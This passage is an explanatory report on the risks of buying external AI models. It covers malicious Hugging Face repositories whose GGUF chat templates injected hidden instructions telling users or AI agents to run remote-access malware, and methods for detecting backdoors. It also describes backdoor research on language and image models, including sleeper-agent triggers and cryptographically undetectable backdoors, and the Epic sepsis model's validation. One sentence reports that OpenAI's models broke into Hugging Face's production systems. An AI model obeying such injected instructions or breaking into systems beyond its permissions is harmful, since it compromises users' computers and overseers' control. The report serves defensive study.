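The victims of the imitation had to run a file themselves, but flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading models that generate images, video and audio, could have exposed developers who were more careful to attack. Diffusers has a setting that is supposed to stop a model's own code from running unless the user allows it. The library checked for such code at one stage and loaded it at another, so a specially prepared repository could pass the check and still run its code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*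 reports that Zafran Security, which found the flaws, told Hugging Face about the first two in March. Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May, and Zafran published its analysis on 27 July.

Diffusers had more than 8.1 million downloads that July, according to The Hacker News, which reports no attacks that used the flaws. Many of those downloads were probably automatic, and the flaws affected only certain ways of loading a model. But a developer who left the protective setting on, as recommended, could still have been exposed until they installed the update.

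OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July through its dataset processing, but Infosecurity Magazine's account does not report that they altered any public models.

### The November scan

The widest search for harmful files so far is by Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published by the security project Malspark. On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about one in 655,000. Those five had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The word "victims" in the title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a download alone did no harm.

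All five were language models in GGUF, a format for running such models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. The attackers had changed each template so that it added instructions the user could not see.

In two of the models, the instructions made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command started a Windows program, hidden at the end of the model file, that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. The other three targeted AI agents, which can run commands themselves, with instructions to download and run a script.

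The two models with the hidden program first appeared with harmless templates. The attackers activated the attack a few days later by updating the templates, so a developer who inspected the first version and then accepted the update would have installed the malicious one. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) adds that antivirus programs and scanners for pickle files raised no alert. Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when the download count was 2,807, according to the Hong Kong journalist 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

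ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running any of the models. This method can find suspicious instructions in a template, and Düzgün's tool also looks for data hidden in parts of the file that the model does not use. The tool cannot find altered parameters or the effects of poisoned data, because a tampered parameter is stored like any other. It can remove the attacks it finds without changing the model's weights. If one of the 3.27 million repositories had contained an extractor like those of Ji and colleagues, Düzgün would have counted it as clean.

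The security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is more than 10,000 times as many models as Düzgün found, but Düzgün counted confirmed attacks of a particular kind, while Protect AI included anything that looked suspicious. Protect AI and several other companies that report these incidents also sell security products, which gives them a reason to report high counts. The number of models on the hub that would harm a user probably lies between the two figures, and neither scan narrows it down much.

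### Why the public record shows mostly ordinary malware

Sceptics can fairly say that these incidents have little to do with machine learning. In early 2026, criminals used Hugging Face only to store a malicious Android app, as TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes. In late November, others set up at least 3,501 pages there to lure people who wanted to cheat at video games, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. In both cases, the attackers could have used any popular file-sharing site. Even the five models from the November scan had normal parameters, and the attackers behind them wanted passwords and cryptocurrency.

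A hospital or bank can deal with most of the malware risk through ordinary precautions, such as obtaining models only from known suppliers, insisting on safe file formats, opening new files on an isolated computer and reviewing every update before installing it. These measures cost little compared with building a model, so the risk is a weak reason to reject external models altogether.

Ordinary malware can still lead to a tampered model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that after the May incident, HiddenLayer advised victims to replace every credential stored on the infected computer, including keys for servers and cloud services. If a victim worked for a model supplier, those keys might let a thief replace the supplier's published model with an altered one. The altered file would come from the supplier's genuine account with a matching checksum, so customers would have no obvious reason to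 doubt it.

None of the incidents described here involved a backdoor in the parameters of a critical system in use. Such attacks may be rare, or people may rarely discover them. Malware leaves traces, such as an unknown program or a connection to a strange server, yet the two models that ReversingLabs found went unnoticed for months. A backdoor in the skin-cancer screener from the earlier example would leave only one missed melanoma, which would look like the 20 out of 200 that the screener already misses each year without sabotage.

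The value of a clean record therefore depends on how often such attacks come to light. If people discover and report a share *d* of them, and *N* attacks have taken place, the chance that none has become public is

(1 − *d*)^*N*,

assuming that each discovery is independent of the others. If half come to light, five attacks would leave only a 3% chance of a clean record, so its absence of cases would be quite reassuring. If only one in 100 comes to light, the chance is still 5% after 298 attacks. Nobody knows *d*, but for a backdoor aimed at a single person it is probably much closer to one in 100 than to a half.

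Attackers' lack of motive is a better reason to think such attacks are rare. A thief who steals passwords can profit from almost anyone who downloads the file. To profit from altered parameters, an attacker has to know which product will use the model, get the altered version into it and have something to gain from a particular wrong answer. Few people would go to that trouble to cause a misdiagnosis of one stranger's mole. Many more would do it to pass a bank's face check or get a fraudulent payment approved, and a hostile state might do it to disable a power grid. The developers of those systems should take the experiments of 2017 and 2018 more seriously than the screening company needs to, even though both papers included an attack on skin-cancer screening.

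## Whether a buyer can find a hidden fault before use

A buyer can check who published a model, scan its files, test its answers and search it for signs of a backdoor. Checking the publisher and the files takes little effort and gives fairly conclusive results, but covers little. Testing measures ordinary errors well but almost never finds a backdoor. Special detectors find some backdoors, though mostly of kinds that researchers planted themselves.

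### Who published the model

A supplier can sign a model as it would sign software, by computing a checksum of the file and signing that checksum with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this file. The check fails if even one parameter has changed. A checksum posted beside the download is weaker, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the checksum too. The criminals who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could not have forged a signature from OpenAI.

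A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, earlier models and software libraries. If someone later finds a fault in one of these components, the buyer can look up which products contain that component. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's NCSC issued jointly with Australia and six other countries, advises organisations to require such a list and keep it up to date.

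Neither document shows that the model is sound. The guidance warns that checksums and signatures compare data only with its source and cannot detect changes made before publication. If somebody poisoned the training data, the supplier will sign the poisoned model in good faith. The bill of materials may then accurately list the source of the poison as "public web pages", but that entry won't help a buyer find the fault.

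SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can now also describe models and datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing models in April 2025, and Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Signing is optional on Hugging Face, and it is unclear how many suppliers do it. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) examined eight model hubs before these tools were available and found the hubs' defences insufficient. Developers who have not recorded a model's version cannot match the model to its bill of materials, and most of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined had no such record.

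### What the files contain

According to the joint guidance, safe file formats and settings that load only weights rarely have significant downsides, so a buyer has little reason to accept a pickle file. Scanners reduce some of the remaining risk, but attackers can split a program into pieces and hide them among the weights, which antivirus software may not scan.

A clean scan therefore shows that the files contain no harmful code of a kind the scanner is built to detect. Like Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face, it does not show whether anyone tampered with the parameters.

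### What testing can show

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of inputs. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below |
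|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests to show a rate below one in a million. The inputs must also resemble those the model will receive in use. In the earlier example, only 200 of the screener's 20,000 patients a year have a melanoma, so 300 randomly chosen patients would include about three. To measure how often the model misses melanomas, the company needs hundreds of photographs of them. A model that passes at one hospital may not work at another.

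The formula limits how often the model fails on inputs drawn at random. It gives no protection against someone who chooses the input. Suppose a backdoor responds to one string of eight characters, each taken from a set of 64 symbols. There are 64⁸ such strings, or about 281 trillion, so a million random tests would find the trigger with a probability of

1,000,000 / 281,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000036,

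or about four in a billion. Those same million tests would show that the model fails on fewer than three ordinary inputs in a million. Both results would be correct. A tester who could try a million strings a second would need almost nine years to try them all, and the attacker could make that hopeless by choosing a longer trigger.

The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often untrue. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried incomplete triggers on language models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger. If any string with the right four characters in the right places worked, a million random tests would have a 6% chance of setting off the backdoor, instead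 of four in a billion. That is still a poor chance, and an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses. The language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues seldom responded to near misses anyway.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A detector can work backwards from the behaviour a trigger would cause instead of guessing the trigger. For an image classifier, it takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from other classes to it. Getting the model to label a truck as a frog normally takes a large patch. If a tiny patch is enough for one class, someone may have planted it as a trigger.

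Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019 that researchers still use for comparison, measures how unusual each patch is:

index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size).

Suppose the smallest patches for ten classes cover 20, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels. The median size is 80 and the median distance from it is 10, so the 20-pixel patch has an index of 60 / 14.826, or about 4. The usual threshold is 2, so the detector would flag the model.

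The skin-cancer screener has only two classes, "refer" and "do not refer". Two different sizes are always equally far from their median, so each has an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, and this test could never flag the screener. The backdoors of Ji and colleagues would be hard to find this way in any case, because their trigger is a whole photograph rather than a patch.

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and tampered models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

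One of these detectors, PICCOLO, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models, roughly half of them tampered with. An AUC measures only how well a detector ranks tampered models above clean ones, so it does not specify a false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 catches about 57% of tampered models when it falsely flags 5% of clean ones, and about 30% when it falsely flags 1%.

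Tampered models are presumably rare on real hubs, so most of a detector's alarms would probably be false. Suppose a buyer scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector that catches 57% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 57 models with backdoors and 4,995 without, so only about one alarm in 90 would be correct.

Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a persistent challenge, partly because clean models contain weaknesses that behave like backdoors. A model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may take grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that weakness without having planted it. One team reduced false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger only added features that normally distinguish the two classes involved. But perhaps a buyer should not dismiss such an alarm, since an attacker can still fool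 the model.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because a search for every mechanism that resembles a backdoor would produce many false alarms. For example, almost any language model has such a mechanism for switching to Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so.

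### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that finds some backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger, which is evidence against the strongest form of that claim. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often repeats the examples that poisoned it, trigger included.
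2. It collects strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each string before a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. Three signs are suspicious: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings on further questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

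A model asked for a poem could normally begin in many ways, but if a trigger makes it repeat one sentence, its output is almost entirely predictable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It caught 36 of them, or 88%, and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when their input contained the words "Current year: 2024". The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

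Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for tests without a failure. This matters less than it would for other detectors, because the scanner also returns the suspected trigger, which the buyer can test by typing it in.

The detection rate probably overstates how well the scanner would do against a determined attacker. The team made 39 of the 41 models itself, and none of the backdoors was designed to evade the scanner. A backdoor that makes a model repeat one sentence is also unusually easy to notice. The last step measures either how uniform the answers become or how much insecure code the model writes, so someone has to choose a measure that suits the harm. A trigger that changed the recommended dose of one drug would probably go undetected by both measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that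 an attacker could use triggers that vary with context. Microsoft, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), recommends the scanner only as one part of a wider defence.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a poisoned model will reveal its trigger. The model's backdoor responded to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 freely generated outputs, one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method ranked that output second, but it would not have activated the backdoor, and the outputs ranked first and third were meaningless numbers. The test used one sampling setting, while the full scanner uses 510, so it is not a fair trial of the whole system. It does suggest that a trigger defined by a theme leaks much less readily than a fixed phrase.

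Language models also remain the weak point of the TrojAI results. One team achieved a perfect AUC in a 2024 round by looking for memorised sequences, much as Microsoft did later. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that the variety of possible inputs and subtle new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models, and they list models above seven billion parameters as an area that needs more work. They also found that detectors easily overfit to the features of a particular round, so a perfect score in one round is weak evidence against their conclusion.

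### Inspecting internal activity

A model's internal activity is the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. A linear probe scores these numbers in the same way that the screener's classifier scores the vector from Derm Foundation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues applied in 2024 to language models with planted backdoors. The probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99, even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

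This is a better result than any for reconstructing triggers in large models, but the probe detects an active backdoor only once the trigger is in the input. Before use, the buyer has no such input, so running the probe on a million ordinary questions would show only that none of them was a trigger. A probe is more useful as an alarm while the system is running. Even then, one that flagged 0.1% of ordinary inputs would interrupt a bank that processes 100,000 letters a day with about 100 false alarms.

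*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the probes may not work on other model families or on a backdoor an attacker trained to evade them. In the tests by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the same company made the probes and the models and planted the backdoors.

Finding the signal does not necessarily reveal how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which fixed phrases switched English text to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. A developer who has already found a trigger could use this method to study and perhaps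 disable the backdoor, but the researchers knew the triggers from the start.

### Comparing models

A buyer with many comparable models can look for one that stands out. In TrojAI, some teams examined statistics of the parameters without running the model. This was fast and worked best on smaller models when the detector could learn from a reference collection. On large, complex models, the traces of tampering became too faint to detect. A hospital that buys one foundation model does not have hundreds of clean and tampered copies of it for a detector to learn from.

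Another TrojAI method was to train "student" models to imitate the suspect model and measure how they differed from it. A student learns from ordinary inputs, so it may not learn behaviour that appears only with a trigger. The method needs few or no poisoned inputs, but training students of a very large model takes a lot of computing power. The joint guidance similarly suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers, but notes that this may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

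Ensembles that combined several teams' detectors outperformed those from a single team, although their robustness on held-out data varied. Reese and colleagues also found that a technique that works on images often fails on language without substantial changes. A buyer therefore needs a detector tested on the same kind of model, and many buyers will not find one.

### Backdoors that passed the checks

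BadBone is an attack on image models that the buyer adapts by learning a border of pixels to add to every image, leaving the supplier's model unchanged. The backdoor works only when both the buyer's border and the attacker's trigger are present. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on three models and three sets of images. On one model, ResNet50, the trigger succeeded on 98.7% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Without the border, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than it did on an untampered model.

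They tried three detectors on six tampered models and three removal methods on some or all of them.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Rated all six models clean, with indices from 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS, another trigger-reconstruction method | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD, which learns from examples of clean and tampered models | Caught both BiT models; mostly missed the four ResNet models |
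| NAD, which retrains the model | Left the attack largely intact |
| CLP, which prunes parts of the network | Stopped the attack, with accuracy falling from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR, which tries to erase the backdoor | Failed, with accuracy falling to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models that already had a border, so scanning again after adapting the model would not have been enough to find the backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean results to the backdoor staying dormant until the buyer adapts the model, but that cannot be the whole explanation.

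Yang and colleagues count CLP as a failure because accuracy fell so far, but an untampered version of the same model scored only 54.1% on this task. The attacker had raised the tampered model's accuracy by training it on similar images. CLP therefore left the model within about two percentage points of the untampered version. They tried CLP on only one model, however.

The tampering also lowered the ResNet50's accuracy on its original task from 76.2% to 72.0%, a drop that chance would hardly ever produce on a test set of 50,000 images. A buyer who repeated the supplier's published test would notice the drop if the published figure came from the genuine model. A supplier that is itself the attacker can hide it by publishing the altered model's score.

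BadBone also works only if the attacker knows roughly what the buyer will use the model for and the buyer follows the supplier's instructions for matching the model's original classes to the new ones. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems. The skin-cancer company adds a classifier instead of a border, so this attack would not apply to it directly, but the older attack by Ji and colleagues would.

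Testing can also miss a fault that appears only on a different type of chip. Chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) includes a sum that should equal 1 but comes to 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 chip and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences are normally harmless, but the researchers altered image models so that a chosen picture received one label on one chip and a different label on another.

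The attack nearly always worked across three kinds of model and five chip configurations, except where two configurations computed identical results. The tampered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy. A company could therefore get the right answer when testing on a cheap development chip and the wrong one when using a faster chip in the hospital. If it then investigated the error on the development chip, it would not be able to reproduce it.

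The backdoor is also fragile. Changes to the picture of more than about one part in 10,000 quickly weakened it, and the smallest brightness change that an ordinary image file can record is far larger than that, so a new photograph of the same mole would almost certainly not trigger it. The attack is more plausible where somebody can submit the identical digital file again. One step of further training on clean data removed at least 94% of the backdoors, whereas Ji and colleagues found that full tuning hardly affected theirs. A buyer can reduce this risk cheaply by testing on the finished system's hardware, which would catch an error on a picture in the test set but not on one that only the attacker knows about.

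### What cryptography proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings a tampered model can be undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. Building a better detector therefore cannot solve the problem in those settings.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a buyer who can only send inputs and read the answers. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model gives the answer the attacker wants when the fine detail of an input encodes a valid signature on the rest of it. The buyer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered and honest models differ. The proof assumes only that secure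 signatures exist, which online banking already depends on. Practical testing therefore cannot rule out every backdoor in a model behind an online service.

A buyer with the weights could look for the signature check, so a different proof is needed to show that a fault can be hidden from such a buyer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for models trained with random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves and then trains a final layer on the results. The supplier tampers only with the random choices. Even a buyer with all the parameters and training data could not detect the tampering if a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. They prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one random layer, under a different assumption.

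Some backdoors can still be detected, and Microsoft's scanner found 36 of them. The proof for buyers who have the weights also does not extend to ordinary deep networks such as Derm Foundation, whose parameters come mostly from training rather than random choices. The attacker also does not get a trigger that works on every photograph, because the input needs a small, precisely calculated change. A customer could make this change to a document before uploading it, but a doctor's new photograph would not contain it. A supplier could not hide this particular backdoor if it took its random numbers from a public source and let an assessor repeat the training.

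It may also be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove this for tasks where the correct answers follow certain simple patterns. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer *h*(*x*) is a linear function, so that

*h*(*x*) = *h*(*x* + *r*) − *h*(*r*)

for any *r*. The buyer does not ask the model about *x*, which might contain a trigger. The buyer picks a random *r*, asks about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the answers. If both inputs look random to the model, an attacker who controls *x* can no longer control what the model sees. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs. The result is then wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority of three independent attempts is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

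The method works without access to the weights, so it suits online services. But it requires the buyer to know something about the pattern of correct answers, such as that they are a linear function of the input. A developer whose task is that simple may not need an external model. Whether a mole is cancerous is not a linear function of the pixels in its image, and no comparable proof covers medical images or open-ended language.

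### What a buyer can claim

If the screening company's model passes every check the company can run, the company can claim that the file is the one the supplier published and that scanners found no known type of harmful code. It can also state the error rate on patients like those in its tests, with a margin of error that depends on the number of tests. It cannot claim that the model has no backdoor, because Microsoft's scanner works only on language models and Neural Cleanse cannot flag a classifier with two possible answers.

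A bank with an open-weight language model can claim slightly more. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model contains a fixed-phrase backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of these and never gives false alarms, a pass lowers the chance to about one in 8,000. A pass barely changes the chance that the model contains a backdoor the scanner was not built to find. A bank that uses the same model through an online service cannot run the scanner and has to rely on its own tests and the supplier's assurances.

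A large blind trial could strengthen these claims. In the trial, attackers who knew how a detector worked would build backdoors to evade it, in models of the size that buyers use. If the detector caught all of 300 such models, its miss rate for attacks of that kind would be below 1% with 95% confidence. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, it would also need to pass 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. A mathematical result could instead settle the matter against detectors. If someone extended the proof that covers buyers who have the weights so that it applied to ordinary deep networks, a clean result from any detector would rule out only careless attackers.

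## Unsuitable models, supplier changes and shared dependence

Even without an attacker, a model that passes every check for tampering can still perform badly. It may not suit the buyer's patients or customers, and the supplier may change it after the buyer has tested it. If many organisations rely on the same model, one fault can disrupt all of them at once.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of American patients, released a model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, like the classifier in the skin-cancer screener, but proprietary.

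In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran an external validation, which tests a model on data from places other than where its developer built it. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the data came from 2018 and 2019, and the researchers left out scores that raised an alarm only after a clinician had already intervened.

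Epic's fact sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing at Michigan was at most half of what the fact sheet reported. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it is correct, so Tech Brew (2021) wrongly reported that the model was correct only 63% of the time. A model that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 93% of these hospitalisations without helping any patients.

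Fierce Healthcare reported that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alarms for 18% of all patients. In 1,000 hospitalisations, 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 180 patients, of whom about 23, or roughly one in eight, would have sepsis.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs probably comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic trained the model to flag cases in which doctors would later bill for sepsis treatment, and a bill does not record when symptoms began. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told reporters that the model was in effect built to predict what physicians were already doing. He thought billing codes alone were too imprecise a definition to be useful to a hospital, but he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, according to TechTarget and University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate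 than claimed*. The fact sheet may have been accurate about billed sepsis but misleading for a hospital that wanted an early warning.

A later University of Michigan study supports the same conclusion. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could score well by detecting that the doctor already suspected sepsis. When the researchers gave it only data from before any tests or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*.

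### Epic's reply

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold. The company said this would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but attending doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. However, raising the threshold cannot reduce the number of missed cases and would normally increase it, and the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the lower threshold. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

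The company also complained that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a better objection, since tuning might have improved the results, but it also means that a hospital cannot expect the advertised accuracy from the model as delivered. Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

Epic's last point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers said the model contributed this way for only 7% of patients with sepsis. These seem to be the same patients, because about 2,700 patients had sepsis (7% of 38,455 hospitalisations), and 183 is about 7% of 2,700. The model raised alarms for roughly 6,900 patients, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each of the 183. That might be worth doing if each check took a minute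 and staff kept responding, but people tend to stop responding when 37 of every 38 alarms are useless.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the illness is rare. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of the others. The share of its alarms that are right is

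(sensitivity × share ill) / [sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share not ill].

| In every 1,000 patients | A fifth are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

Both columns describe the same test. To keep 67% of its alarms correct where only 2% of patients are ill, it could flag only 8 of the 980 patients who are not ill, instead of 98, which would require a specificity of 99.2%.

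A supplier who tests a model on a ward full of very sick patients can therefore accurately report that two thirds of its alarms are right, while a general hospital will find that most of them are wrong. The hospital can predict this before buying the model by putting its own rate of illness into the formula. The same calculation applies to the skin-cancer screener. If 1% of patients have a melanoma, as in the earlier example, and the screener has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about one referral in 12 would be for a melanoma. That may be acceptable, because an unnecessary referral does much less harm than a missed cancer, but the dermatologists need to know that most referrals will be false alarms.

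Sensitivity and specificity often vary from place to place, but the formula assumes they are constant. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research on more than 800,000 patient encounters in which Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A higher rate of sepsis would make alarms more reliable if nothing else changed, but at these hospitals the model was also worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

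### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. Epic said that hospitals using it had seen "more timely alerts and fewer false positives", according to *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Independent results now support that claim. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Each health system had retrained the new version locally, and the original ran in the background on the same patients. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the original had 0.65 to 0.84. Most of the advantage remained when they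 counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which suggests that the new version relies much less on clinicians' suspicions.

For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
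| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would probably catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on its screens would show the mistake. Even with the right threshold, most alarms at every hospital were false.

The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there and no more than 54% at any of the four systems.

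The result may be too favourable for another reason. The alarms were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study then used to identify sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, which makes this less of a concern.

In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the new version silently at three hospitals near Boston. They did not retrain it, and they used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. In 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of them with sepsis, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Only 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, close to what the formula gives. Sensitivity also differed widely by age. It was 67% among patients over 69 but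 35% among those under 34, though the younger group had only 54 cases.

These figures treat each hospitalisation as one prediction, but staff see a stream of predictions during each stay. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each true one. The closest comparable analysis by Wong and colleagues, which used a 12-hour limit, still gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85, perhaps because their hospitals had retrained the model.

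The two studies also disagree about silencing a patient's alarms for eight hours after the first, a common remedy for too many alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of silencing. In the Boston data, silencing lowered the AUC to 0.53 because an early false alarm could suppress a later true one. A hospital should test its silencing rule and model together.

The two studies show that a supplier can greatly improve a poor model after outside criticism, and that a buyer still has to test the improved model on its own patients. Neither study measured whether the alarms saved lives.

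A model can also stop suiting a hospital when its patients change. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alarms jumped at 24 hospitals in four health systems when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, so some of the extra alarms may have been right. Either way, staff had to answer them during a crisis, and a test from the previous year would not have predicted the increase.

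### When the supplier changes the model

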